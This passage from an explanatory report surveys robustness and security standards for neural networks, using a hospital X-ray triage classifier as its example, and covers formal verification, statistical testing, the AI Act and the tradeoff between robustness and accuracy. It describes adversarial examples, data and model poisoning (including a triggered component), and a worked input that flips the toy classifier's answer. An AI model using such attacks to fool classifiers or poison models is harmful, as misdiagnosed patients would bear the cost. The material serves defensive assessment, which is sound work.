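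If it hasn't, the assessor returns to whichever earlier step needs repair, which may mean changing the metrics. That is reasonable if the test was badly designed. But a maker whose classifier failed could swap the metric for one the classifier passes, and a technical report can't forbid this. The hospital should therefore ask for a record of every round of testing.

### Part 2: what to prove, and for which inputs

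Part 2 covers formal methods (ISO/IEC, 2023). The assessor represents the network as a mathematical function, states the requirement mathematically, and applies a method to check whether the function meets the requirement. The result is a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive answer.

The requirement can concern any of four properties:

- **Stability** is the extent to which the output stays the same when the input changes. The assessor can ask whether the classifier's answer survives every change up to a given size, or ask for the largest change it always survives.
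- **Sensitivity** is the extent to which the output varies. A requirement might be that the urgency score never moves by more than 0.1.
- **Relevance** concerns which inputs affect the output most. The edge of the lung should matter more than a printed tag in the corner of the image.
- **Reachability** concerns whether a system that acts on its surroundings can end up in a given set of states, such as a drone flying too close to a building. It has little bearing on a classifier that only sorts images.

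To prove that a network still performs well on noisy inputs, the assessor must state a stability property. A note under the definition of sensitivity contradicts that definition by describing a more sensitive network as less likely to change its outputs when a change is informative. The 2022 draft had the opposite description, so the contradiction is probably an editing error. A report that mentions "high sensitivity" should explain which meaning it uses.

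The assessor also has to define the domain, the set of possible inputs, using clear attributes. For the X-ray classifier, these might be the image size, the range of brightness and the angle of the patient. ISO/IEC gives medical scans as an example, since two scans of the same patient are never identical.

Most proofs are local, meaning they cover only variations of one test image. An assessor might prove that the classifier gives the same answer for every rotation of a particular X-ray by up to five degrees, but the proof would not cover the next patient's X-ray. If such proofs succeed for 900 of 1,000 test images, the result is still only a statistical estimate of how often they would succeed for new patients.

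A global property covers every permitted input. Such a property is easier to write when each input variable has a meaning of its own, as in a collision-avoidance system that takes the positions and speeds of two aircraft. A single pixel of an X-ray means very little. To state that the classifier flags every collapsed lung, the assessor would need a mathematical description of all images of collapsed lungs, which would make the classifier unnecessary.

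### A proof by hand

A classifier with two inputs is small enough to check on paper. Let x1 and x2 be the brightness of two regions of an image, on a scale from 0 to 1. The classifier answers "urgent" when its decision margin is above zero:

m = 3x1 − 2x2 + 0.2

For an image where both regions have a brightness of 0.5, the margin is 1.5 − 1 + 0.2, or 0.7. The assessor wants to prove that the answer stays "urgent" if each input changes by at most ε. The most harmful change darkens the first region by ε, which lowers the margin by 3ε, and brightens the second by ε, which lowers it by another 2ε. The margin therefore falls by at most 5ε.

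With ε at 0.1, the margin can't fall below 0.2, so the decision is stable. With ε at 0.2, the margin can fall to −0.3. The image with x1 at 0.3 and x2 at 0.7 is a counterexample, which anyone can check by putting those values into the formula. The decision is stable for any ε below 0.7/5, or 0.14.

Part 2 covers several types of methods for real networks, including solvers and abstract interpretation. A solver turns the network and the requirement into equations and either/or conditions, then searches for an input that breaks the requirement. With enough time, a complete solver finds one or proves that none exists. Abstract interpretation sends a set of inputs through the network at once. At each layer, it replaces the true set of values with a simpler set that contains it, such as an interval for each value. It is usually much faster than a solver, but it may give no answer.

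### Why the bounds loosen

The same margin can come from a network with two layers. The first layer computes

a = x1 + x2
b = x1 − x2 + 1

and the second computes

m = 0.5a + 2.5b − 2.3

Many networks replace negative values with zero between layers, an operation called ReLU. Here a and b stay positive for all the changes considered, so ReLU has no effect.

With ε at 0.13, x1 and x2 each lie between 0.37 and 0.63, so a and b each lie between 0.74 and 1.26. They can't both be 0.74, because a reaches 0.74 only if the second region is dark, and b only if that region is bright. The interval method doesn't account for a and b depending on the same x2, so it can't rule out both being 0.74, which would make m −0.08.

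| ε | True lowest margin | Lowest margin from intervals | Result from intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | Proof |
| 0.13 | 0.05 | −0.08 | Inconclusive, although the decision is stable |
| 0.20 | −0.30 | −0.50 | Inconclusive, although a counterexample exists |

The error builds up from layer to layer. If each layer computes the sum and the difference of the previous layer's two values, the intervals are twice as wide as the true ranges after two layers, and 32 times as wide after ten.

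One remedy is to split the inputs into smaller sets and check each separately. With ε at 0.13, the intervals prove the decision stable for all values of x2 up to 0.5. The upper half remains inconclusive, but splitting it in two gives a conclusive result for each piece. A large network may need an enormous number of splits. Another remedy is to use a zonotope, a shape that records how different values depend on the same inputs and would give the exact answer of 0.05 here. Zonotopes also become approximate when ReLU has an effect, because a value that might be positive or negative produces two cases. A solver that treats the cases separately could have to check more than a billion combinations for only 30 such values.

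### How far verification scales

The annual competition VNN-COMP tests what these methods can do. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool gets 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for an incorrect one. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports results for 13 tools on 24 sets of problems in the main track. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports eight teams and 16 sets the year before.

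The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems, or 94 per cent. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. The tool combines fast bounds on each layer with repeated splitting. Its results varied widely between sets:

| Problem set | Networks | Problems | Proved | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 parameters, 5 inputs | 186 | 139 | 47 |
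| VGG-16, photographs | 138 million parameters | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100, small photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters | 200 | 127 | 33 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 parameters | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| Hard cases from certified training | Six convolutional networks | 60 | 27 | 11 |
| Traffic signs | Networks with mostly two-valued weights | 45 | 0 | 36 |

The number of parameters isn't the only obstacle to verification. The winner settled every problem for VGG-16, the largest network in the main track, although there were only 18 and some allowed changes to just one pixel. The vision transformers are about two thousand times smaller but contain more complicated operations, and their designers had already reduced the number of layers to make them easier to verify.

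The hospital can't infer from the 94 per cent how often a tool would settle questions about its own classifier, because the people who propose problems often remove easy ones and the entrants vote on which sets go into the main track. Kaulen ran a test that is a better guide, using six networks trained to be easy to certify, with 10,000 test images for each network and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 5 per cent of the images overall and on 14 per cent for the worst network. The results would probably be much worse for an ordinary classifier trained without certification in mind.

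A hospital that added a language model to read referral letters would get even less help. The main track has one set of language problems, and the networks in it have about 4,000 parameters each. These networks classify numerical summaries of sentences, and the proofs don't cover the much larger model that produces the summaries.

The tools also make mistakes. NeuralSAT gave 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, far more than the winner. But the proposers had removed most cases with known counterexamples and warned that the set might therefore not reveal faulty tools. The runner-up, Vibecheck, made no recorded errors in the main track and settled 3,108 problems. Its developers created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding assistant.

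An assessor can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but has to trust the tool when it reports a proof. The competition doesn't yet require a proof that a separate program can check, though its organisers want this eventually. Until then, it would be sensible to run two unrelated tools on the classifier and investigate any disagreement.

### Part 3: statistical methods throughout a system's life

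Part 3 has had a slow start. Filip (2024), in *WG 3 Convenor Closing Report*, told the parent committee that the project had cancelled two meetings for lack of contributions. The national bodies have since voted on the draft, and ISO/IEC project data list its latest stage as 40.60 (close of voting), dated 28 April 2026.

The ISO/IEC draft requires the assessor to state whether a test covers unusual conditions within the intended domain or conditions outside it. If a maker designs an X-ray classifier for adults, a grainy X-ray of an adult is within the domain and an X-ray of a child is outside it. Testing the classifier on children's X-rays doesn't commit the maker to supporting that use, but the results help a hospital know what to expect if someone submits one anyway.

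The assessment starts before development, when the organisation specifies the robustness objectives and how to measure them. It should also set thresholds then. If it doesn't, it must set them during development in light of the system's baseline performance, which gives the organisation some room to choose limits that the system will meet. During validation, the assessor must test each kind of disturbance separately where possible, then test meaningful combinations, such as an X-ray that is both grainy and tilted.

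Assessment continues after the hospital installs the classifier. The draft recommends checking whether a change of hardware or numerical precision has affected robustness. It also requires regular tests on fresh, representative data against the original thresholds, more often if the risk is higher. A network that keeps learning needs tests on both the old and the new kinds of data. This testing could be expensive for a hospital, since someone has to label the new X-rays for any test that measures accuracy.

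Some tests need no labels. For example, the assessor can tilt 1,000 X-rays by two degrees and count how many classifications change. If 12 change, the failure rate is 1.2 per cent. The draft also describes methods based on how well the data separate into classes and on the curvature of the network's outputs, but recommends using these only to compare networks, not as an absolute measure of robustness.

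### What 3,000 clean tests show

Another method in the draft estimates the probability of a failure and compares it with a critical probability set in advance. In the simplest version, the assessor tests 3,000 randomly chosen cases and finds no failures. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)^3000. Setting that chance to 5 per cent gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

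So the assessor can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is at most about 0.1 per cent. In general, n tests without a failure give a limit of roughly 3/n, so a limit of one in a million would take three million tests. At a rate of 0.1 per cent, a hospital that takes 200 X-rays a day could have a failure every five days on average.

The calculation assumes that the cases are independent and come from the conditions in which the hospital will use the classifier. If the assessor tested 3,000 noisy copies of one X-ray, the limit would apply only to noise on that X-ray.

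As with the noise test, a good result does not rule out failures that an attacker could find by searching. In the two-input example, with ε at 0.142, only about one in 10,000 of the permitted changes turns "urgent" into "routine". A test of 3,000 random changes would find none of them 73 per cent of the time, and the limit of 0.1 per cent would be correct. But an attacker who knows the formula can succeed on the first try by setting x1 to 0.358 and x2 to 0.642, which gives a margin of −0.01.

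Assessors can look for rare failures more efficiently with multi-level splitting, which the draft also mentions. They might start with random changes, keep the tenth with the lowest margins, vary those at random, and again keep the lowest tenth. If the margin reaches zero after six rounds, the estimated failure rate is 0.1^6, or one in a million, and the estimate may have taken only thousands of tests. The method can find counterexamples, but as ISO/IEC acknowledges, such statistical methods give no guarantee when they find none.

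### What the series leaves out

Neither Part 1 nor the draft of Part 3 gives a numerical threshold, so the hospital and the maker still have to agree on one. One of the key issues Filip listed for the working group was the need for verifiable requirements that could become harmonised standards in Europe. The European draft on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, is meant to contain requirements, and ETUC reported in February that the drafting group was about to submit it to the Commission.

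Part 3 covers attackers only briefly. It counts adversarial robustness as robustness within the intended domain, and its subclause on measuring adversarial robustness is two sentences long. The assessor is to set a maximum perturbation and calculate how often the network gets the altered inputs wrong. The suggested methods include projected gradient descent and the Fast Gradient Sign Method, which takes only a single step in the direction that increases the network's loss. The subclause doesn't call for a threat model or an attack budget. A maker could therefore run only the single-step attack and report a low error rate using a method that the draft names.

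The series also offers less help with systems that aren't classifiers. Part 1 has metrics for networks that predict a number, but it leaves out metrics for specific tasks such as translation. Stability is a poor requirement for a chatbot, which can give two differently worded answers that are equally good. All three parts cover only neural networks, so they don't apply to decision trees, for example. A possible Part 5 would extend the methods to other algorithms. ISO/IEC registered it as a preliminary project in May 2024, but that October Filip reported it needed more work.

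Other projects may fill some of these gaps. ISO/IEC 42119 is a series on testing AI systems in general. Its planned parts include one on red teaming, in which people play the attacker, and one on systems that generate text from prompts. According to ETUC, ISO/IEC members have also approved a project on evaluating large language models, which is to cover testing methods and uses in healthcare.

DIN's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 25864* lists a project, begun on 17 February 2026, on assessing the resilience of AI systems. Resilience usually means the ability to recover after something goes wrong. A robustness test can show how often the classifier fails on grainy images, but after a faulty update the hospital would also want to know how long it takes to notice the problem, restore the old version and find the patients whose X-rays were in the wrong queue.

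## Do standards treat adversarial robustness as reliability or as security?

Standards treat adversarial robustness as both reliability and security, sometimes in the same document. ISO/IEC's draft on statistical testing treats an X-ray altered to fool a classifier as a disturbance the classifier should withstand, like grain or tilt, whereas a security standard treats the same X-ray as an attack. The choice affects who tests the classifier, what they report, and whether anyone tests it again after the hospital has bought it.

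### NIST's two headings

NIST's framework includes robustness in "valid and reliable" and defines it as maintaining performance under a variety of circumstances. It mentions adversarial examples only under "secure and resilient", along with model theft and data poisoning (tampering with the examples a model learns from), even though an attack seems to be one of those circumstances. One sentence links the two factors by saying that resilience "relates to robustness" but extends to adversarial use of the model or its data. NIST doesn't specify which factor a test under attack should count towards. A maker could therefore report the noise test under "valid and reliable" and, under "secure and resilient", show only that it follows NIST's general cybersecurity guidelines, without ever attacking the classifier.

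NIST has since covered the security side in much more detail. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (NIST AI 100-2, 2025), by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, is a taxonomy of attacks. It deals separately with predictive systems, such as the X-ray classifier, and generative systems, such as chatbots. It classifies attacks by stage and by the attacker's goal, capability and knowledge.

| Aspect of the attack | Categories for predictive systems | Example with the X-ray classifier |
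|---|---|---|
| Stage | Training; deployment | Mislabelling training images; altering a new patient's X-ray |
| Goal | Availability breakdown; integrity violation; privacy compromise | Making the classifier useless for everyone; getting a collapsed lung marked as routine; finding out whose images were in the training set |
| Capability | Control of training data, labels, model, source code or test inputs; query access | A clinic that supplies training images; an outsider who can only submit X-rays |
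| Knowledge | Full (white-box); partial (grey-box); none (black-box) | A former employee with the weights; a rival who knows the type of network; a stranger |

For generative systems, the taxonomy adds a fourth goal, misuse, which covers jailbreaks. An adversarial example belongs to the deployment stage and violates integrity. Filling in all four rows gives the hospital most of a threat model. However, the taxonomy has no pass marks, so a maker can use it to describe an attack precisely without finding out how often it works.

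### Separate committees at ISO/IEC, and ETSI's standard

At ISO/IEC, the treatment depends on the subcommittee. SC 42 writes the 24029 series and the quality model that places robustness under reliability. SC 27, the subcommittee for information security, is responsible for ISO/IEC 27090, which gives guidance on security threats to AI systems. ISO/IEC 27090 was still a draft in May 2026, but it already had some influence in Europe. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the draft cybersecurity standard prEN 18282, takes its definitions of data poisoning and model theft from ISO/IEC 27090 with small changes. AI Standards Hub's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24027:2023* (2023) also lists a European work item called "Contributions towards ISO/IEC 27090".

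ETSI places adversarial robustness under security. Its *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2026) treats AI security as a branch of cybersecurity. An earlier ETSI technical specification with the same title arranges its principles by life-cycle phase, starting with secure design. The third principle is to evaluate threats and manage risks, and the ninth is to "conduct appropriate testing and evaluation". That order makes sense because testers need to know the threats to choose which attacks to run. But "appropriate" leaves the maker of the X-ray classifier to decide how strong those attacks should be.

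The same test can be used to assess security or reliability, so the tests themselves don't settle where adversarial robustness belongs. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security Testing of AI* (2024) covers adversarial attacks, which it sorts by whether the attacker has full knowledge of the model or none. It also covers metamorphic testing, in which the tester changes an input in a way that should leave the answer unchanged. For example, a tester might tilt 1,000 X-rays by two degrees and count how many classifications change. ISO/IEC's robustness draft uses this kind of test to assess reliability.

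### The line in the AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Paragraph 4, on robustness, requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its surroundings. It mentions backups as one solution and includes a rule for systems that keep learning and might reinforce their own biased outputs. Paragraph 5, on cybersecurity, requires resilience against unauthorised third parties who exploit a system's vulnerabilities to alter its use, outputs or performance. It explicitly covers adversarial examples.

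The Act therefore classes adversarial robustness as cybersecurity, despite its name. If the hospital's contract required "robustness within the meaning of Article 15(4)", the maker could argue that it had promised nothing about altered X-rays.

The Commission's request for standards divides the work in the same way. Accuracy and robustness are items 6 and 7, according to StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements to the CEN/CLC JTC 21*, a call for volunteers from an EU-funded project that supports standards experts. BSI's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI systems*, the proposal that led to prEN 18282, reproduces item 8, which covers cybersecurity and gives adversarial examples as a way of manipulating "trained models". This is wrong, because the attacker changes the X-ray, not the model. A security team that took the wording literally might check the model file for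 changes, find none and conclude that there had been no attack. The Act itself correctly refers to inputs designed to cause a mistake.

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also treated the subject as more than a security matter. Its *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation*, written while the AI Act was still a draft, reviewed standards first under a narrow sense of cybersecurity and then under trustworthiness.

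### How robustness came to have a draft of its own

The European committee JTC 21 gave paragraph 4 to WG 4, its working group on foundational and societal aspects, and paragraph 5 to WG 5, its working group on cybersecurity. WG 4's document, prEN 18229, started as a single trustworthiness framework meant to cover five items of the request: logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. StandICT.eu was "urgently looking for experts" on accuracy and robustness.

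The framework was then split into two parts. Part 1 covered logging, transparency and human oversight, according to *prSRPS EN 18229:2025* (2025), an entry in the catalogue of Serbia's standards institute (ISS). Part 2 covered accuracy and robustness, and ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-2:2025* (2025) lists 6 January 2026 as the end of Part 2's comment period. Part 2 did not go to public enquiry in that form.

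Part 1 was split up first. In March, ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) listed a new Part 3 on transparency and human oversight. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) shows that Part 1 covered only logging when it went out for public enquiry on 28 May. By July, Portail Qualité listed transparency as Part 2 and human oversight as Part 3, and its list of major standards had no part for accuracy or robustness. Accuracy and robustness reappeared as separate projects on 4 August. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists robustness as Part 5, and a companion DIN entry lists accuracy as Part 4.

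DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) still lists Part 2 under its old title, "Accuracy and robustness", but the abstract below it is about transparency, and the draft is dated January 2027. A hospital that ordered Part 2 to find robustness requirements would probably get a document about transparency.

DIN gives no reason for separating accuracy from robustness. One reason may be speed, since logging could go to enquiry in May without waiting for the more difficult subjects. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, reported in 2024 that committees had often struggled to agree on the scope of new work, which had caused delays. The split also matches the Commission's request, which lists accuracy and robustness as separate items. But the split wasn't necessary for legal recognition, because the Commission notes in the request that the presumption of conformity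 can rest on parts of a standard.

Separating accuracy from robustness could cause trouble for testers, because a robustness test usually measures a change in accuracy. Suppose Part 4 led the maker to report the share of urgent cases caught, while Part 5 let it report the drop in overall accuracy. In the hospital's noise test, the share of urgent cases caught fell by thirty percentage points, while overall accuracy fell by three. The maker could satisfy both parts without reporting the thirty-point fall.

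### What prEN 18282 covers

WG 5's draft is meant to support Article 15(5). Under the draft, the provider (the Act's term for the maker) first describes the system's circumstances, then identifies vulnerabilities and threats, works out which risks matter, selects measures, tests them and documents the result. For the X-ray classifier, the circumstances might include clinics that send images over the internet. A vulnerability might be that faint patterns change the classifier's answer, and a threat might be that someone alters images while they are being sent.

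The measures address the five problems that the Act lists:

| Problem | Meaning in the draft | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Manipulating the data used to train the model, or data it retrieves during use | Someone adds collapsed lungs labelled "routine" to the training images |
| Model poisoning | Manipulating the model's parameters, architecture, training process or pre-trained components | A downloaded component makes the classifier answer "routine" whenever a certain tag appears |
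| Adversarial examples or model evasion | Getting wrong behaviour on particular inputs | Someone adds a faint pattern to an urgent X-ray |
| Confidentiality attacks | Extracting or inferring information about training data, parameters or the system's behaviour | Someone finds out that a patient's image was in the training set |
| Model flaws | Weaknesses in the model's design, configuration or implementation | The classifier answers "routine" when it can't read a file |

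Privacy has the same classification problem as adversarial robustness. The hospital would use membership inference to test privacy, but CEN-CENELEC's draft classifies it as a confidentiality attack.

For each problem, the draft has separate clauses on preventing, detecting, responding, resolving and controlling. With adversarial examples, the maker might prevent some attacks by training the classifier on altered images, and detect others with a program that looks for unusual pixel patterns. It might respond by sending suspicious images straight to a radiologist, and resolve the weakness by retraining the classifier on the attack it had found. Control means limiting the consequences, even if the classifier remains as easy to fool, for example by requiring a radiologist to read every unflagged image within an hour.

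Some of the definitions don't fit this scheme neatly. The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with a small perturbation, compared with a typical or expected input, that produces significantly different and unwanted behaviour. This definition doesn't require an attacker, so a slightly grainy X-ray from an ageing detector could satisfy it. A note adds that attacks rely on "carefully crafting or selecting" adversarial examples, so an attacker may also use an existing image. The definition of model evasion does require an attacker, but it doesn't limit the size of the change. If an attacker added a thick black bar across the lung in an X-ray image, that would be model evasion, but the image probably wouldn't be an adversarial example.

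The entry for model flaws contradicts itself. The definition calls a flaw a weakness that someone exploits, but a note says that flaws "exist independently of external attacks". The note must be right, because otherwise a maker could fix a flaw only after someone had exploited it. The note also means that the fifth item isn't a kind of attack.

### Testing and acceptance in the draft

prEN 18282 has a clause on verification and testing, with separate provisions for poisoning, adversarial attacks, confidentiality, exploitation of the model or algorithm, and red-teaming. The provision on adversarial testing covers how to identify the relevant attacks, how to design and run the tests, and what to assume about the attacker's knowledge. ISO/IEC's robustness draft doesn't call for any such assumption, so on this point the security draft is clearly better. A single-step attack by someone with no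 knowledge of the model would be easy to pass, but a hospital that could read the assumption would at least know how little the pass meant.

Another provision covers life-cycle triggers, the events that should prompt testing. A new version of the classifier would be an obvious trigger. A newly published attack should be another, because it can invalidate an old result even if the classifier has not changed.

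The draft's scope includes "objective criteria" for deciding whether a solution adequately achieves its goal. These probably won't include the hospital's maximum drop of 0.05, because the provision on acceptance criteria takes up only part of one page and the standard has to cover high-risk systems from medical software to tools that screen job applicants. A criterion can be objective without containing a number. For example, an auditor could check whether the maker set a limit before the test and stayed within it, whatever the limit was.

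CEN-CENELEC also allows the provider to use other measures where a technique isn't "reasonably attainable", if the provider justifies them in the technical documentation. It states that the draft doesn't guarantee protection against all possible attacks but aims for appropriate resilience in line with the state of the art. No standard could guarantee full protection, since even a certificate of robustness covers only changes within a stated limit. So if someone fooled the hospital's classifier a month after purchase, this wouldn't by itself show that the maker had departed from the standard.

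### The case for security

A security assessment starts from what an attacker wants and can do, and it can count protections that don't change the model. Suppose the classifier is so fragile that an attacker can always get an urgent X-ray marked as routine. The maker could retrain it so that the attack works only 30 per cent of the time. Alternatively, the hospital could have each X-ray machine add a digital signature to its images and reject any image whose signature doesn't match. If 1 per cent of altered images slip past this check, the chance that an altered urgent X-ray ends up in the routine queue is

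0.01 × 1 = 0.01

compared with 0.30 for retraining alone. With both measures it would be 0.003, if the two kinds of failure are independent. The signature makes the hospital much safer but leaves the classifier's robust accuracy exactly where it was, so a reliability report would show no improvement. (prEN 18282 might not give much credit for it either, because conventional cybersecurity is outside its scope.)

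Security teams also expect their results to go out of date. The noise test remains valid as long as the classifier, the X-ray machines and the patients stay roughly the same. The result of an attack test can become wrong even if none of these changes, because someone may find a stronger attack. ISO/IEC's robustness draft requires regular tests on fresh data, but repeating an old attack on this year's X-rays would not show the hospital how the classifier handles newer attacks.

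### The case for reliability

A reliability assessment produces a figure for how well the system works, but security assessments don't always do so. The maker could carry out every step in prEN 18282, from listing threats to documenting security measures, and the hospital still might not know how many collapsed lungs the classifier would miss under attack. The draft seems to emphasize security measures over testing, with about eleven pages on measures and about three on testing.

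When security testers do report a figure, it is often an attack success rate, which can mislead if it stands alone. Suppose the hospital compares two classifiers on 1,000 X-rays, and the testers attack only the images that each classifier gets right:

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on unaltered images | 900 | 600 |
| Of these, wrong under attack | 90 | 30 |
| Attack success rate | 10% | 5% |
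| Robust accuracy | 0.81 | 0.57 |

A is right far more often than B, both on unaltered images and under attack, and B gets 400 images wrong before any attack. Yet B looks twice as secure when measured by attack success rate. Testers who treat adversarial robustness as part of reliability would notice B's errors immediately, because they start from accuracy on unaltered images.

Treating adversarial robustness as reliability, rather than security, also makes it easier to find out why a classifier is fragile. The fragility exists whether or not anyone attacks the classifier, and the people who can retrain it usually work on the developer's machine-learning team. If the security team withholds its results for fear of helping attackers, the people who could fix the model may never see them.

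On balance, measuring adversarial robustness seems to belong with reliability, and choosing and maintaining the attacks with security. A security specialist would write the threat model, the attacks would run on the same X-rays as the noise test, and the report would give the accuracy under attack and under noise together. The Act doesn't prevent this. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to include the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity against which the provider tested the system, so the hospital is entitled to all three however the standards classify them.

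### What can fall between them

The Act's division depends on whether someone caused the failure on purpose. But a tester often can't tell, and the same image can occur by accident or be used in an attack.

Suppose the classifier misses a collapsed lung whenever the wire of a heart monitor lies exactly along the edge of the lung. This happens by chance in one X-ray in 20,000. A reliability test on 3,000 random X-rays has an 86 per cent chance of containing no such image, since

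(1 − 1/20,000)^3000 ≈ 0.86

Even if one of these images turned up in the test, a single error would hardly change the result. The hospital takes about 73,000 X-rays a year, so it would get three or four of these images annually. If a tenth of them were urgent, it would miss one collapsed lung about every three years. A reliability tester might reasonably accept that rate.

The security tester could miss the problem too, because the usual attacks search for small changes to pixels, while the wire is a real object clearly visible in an unaltered image. A signature check would accept the image because it came straight from the machine. But anyone who knew about the weakness and had access to a patient could put the wire there deliberately. The failure rate for that patient would then be close to 100 per cent, so the one-in-20,000 figure would not reflect the patient's risk.

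A tester has to search among natural variations to find such cases. For example, the tester could take X-rays of collapsed lungs, add wires, necklaces and pacemakers in many positions, and look for the combination on which the model performs worst. This applies an attacker's search method to the natural inputs that a reliability tester uses. Neither the security team nor the reliability team is likely to do this unless the contract assigns the work to one of them.

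Some other cases are also hard to place:

| What happens | Paragraph of Article 15 | Likely home among the standards |
|---|---|---|
| An ageing detector produces grainy images | 4 | prEN 18229-5 |
| An intruder adds a faint pattern to an X-ray | 5 | prEN 18282 |
| An intruder replaces the X-ray with a healthy patient's | 5 | Ordinary IT security standards |
| A monitor wire happens to hide the edge of a lung | 4 | prEN 18229-5 |
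| Someone places the wire there deliberately | 5 | prEN 18282, as model evasion |
| A clinic sharpens its images because its patients are then seen sooner | Unclear | Unclear |

Robust accuracy covers few of the ways a system can fail. When the X-ray of a collapsed lung is replaced with one of a healthy lung, the classifier correctly marks the healthy lung as routine, but the patient with the collapsed lung still waits.

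In the last case, the clinic has permission to send X-rays and may think it is helping its patients. It isn't obviously an "unauthorised third party", or one of the malicious third parties in CEN-CENELEC's definition of cybersecurity for AI. Paragraph 4 may fit better, since it covers faults and inconsistencies that arise from a system's interaction with people. But a tester applying paragraph 4 would probably look for mistakes, not for a clinic that has learned how to move its patients up the queue.

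A defence can itself cause failures. If the security team adds a program that rejects suspicious images, and it wrongly rejects 2 per cent of genuine ones, the hospital has to deal with four rejected X-rays a day. These rejections could go unrecorded, because the accuracy testers may have examined the classifier without the program, and the security team may have counted only the attacks it stopped.

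After a failure, good records can help the hospital work out what happened. Under the CEN-CENELEC logging draft, logs can include changes in both prediction accuracy and security status. If missed cases rose on the same night as an unusual login, the hospital would have reason to suspect an attack. The draft also bases how long the provider must keep logs on whether the possible harm is irreversible, as harm from a late diagnosis of a collapsed lung can be.

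### When the duties apply, and which standards are ready

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, including Article 15. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the AI Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. These products include medical devices, so the later date probably applies to the X-ray classifier. But the AI Act's list also includes systems for triaging emergency patients, so a maker that sells to emergency departments would be wise to prepare for the earlier date.

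The quality management standard, EN 18286, is the only one so far that gives a presumption of conformity. Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) identifies the legal act behind it as Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. According to ETUC, the draft failed to win enough support in the public enquiry, which closed in January and drew 1,288 comments. The standard covers the maker's procedures, so it doesn't help with paragraph 4 or paragraph 5.

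prEN 18282 is further along than the robustness draft. It went to enquiry on 7 May 2026, and DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) gives 15 July as the end of the German consultation. The catalogue entry forecasts publication on 12 January 2027. Part 5 of the trustworthiness framework has existed as a project only since August. For a while, then, makers may have a harmonised standard for attacks but none for ordinary faults, although ordinary faults are probably the more common problem in a hospital.

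The committee may also publish some drafts with known defects. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) allows the committee to save time by skipping the formal vote on a draft that is received favourably at enquiry and leaving the comments for the next version. If the committee does this with prEN 18282, the contradiction over model flaws could remain in the first edition.

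Outsiders can follow little of this work because the standards bodies' rules keep unfinished projects confidential. On 25 November 2026, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration by the Commission but encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more transparent procedures.

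## Does improving one factor make another worse?

Retraining an X-ray classifier to make it harder to fool may cause it to miss more collapsed lungs on ordinary images, or to reveal more about the patients whose images trained it. Some of these conflicts are provably unavoidable under certain assumptions. Others come from a particular training method, and a different method may reduce or remove them.

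### A proof that robustness can cost accuracy

The usual way to make a classifier robust is adversarial training. At each step, the developer attacks the training images, typically with PGD, and adjusts the model to classify the altered images correctly. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found that adversarial training tends to lower accuracy on ordinary images when training data are plentiful. They also described a simple kind of data for which a very accurate classifier can't be robust.

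Each input has one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature indicates the correct label with probability p, and the attacker can't change it enough to reverse it. Each weak feature is a random number whose average is slightly above zero for one label and equally far below zero for the other. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features with averages of 0.03 or −0.03 and a standard deviation of 1. A single weak feature gives the right label 51 per cent of the time, but the average of all 10,000 gives it 99.9 per cent of the time. An attacker who shifts every weak feature by 0.06 towards the other label's average makes them look exactly as they would for that label.

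With p at 0.95, the strong feature contradicts the label that the weak features came from in 5 per cent of ordinary inputs. A classifier with 99 per cent accuracy can be wrong on only 1 per cent, so it can side with the strong feature in at most a fifth of these disagreements. After the attack, the weak features point the wrong way in every input. In 95 per cent of inputs the strong feature is still right, and these inputs look just like the earlier disagreements. The classifier therefore gets at most a fifth of them right, which is 0.95 × 0.2, or 19 per cent. (In the other 5 per cent, every feature points the wrong way. A classifier could get those right only by making more errors on ordinary inputs.) In general,

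robust accuracy ≤ e × p/(1 − p)

where e is the error rate on ordinary inputs. At 96 per cent accuracy the limit rises to 76 per cent. A classifier that uses only the strong feature gets 95 per cent with or without an attack, so giving up four points of accuracy is enough to escape most of the problem. More training data would not change the limit, because it comes from the data's structure and not from a shortage of examples.

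### Whether real images fit the proof

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) replied in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that real image classes are too far apart for this to apply. If every urgent X-ray differs from every routine one by at least 2r, a classifier can assign each image to the nearest class. An alteration smaller than r leaves the image closer to its own class than to the other, so the classifier labels both the original and the altered image correctly.

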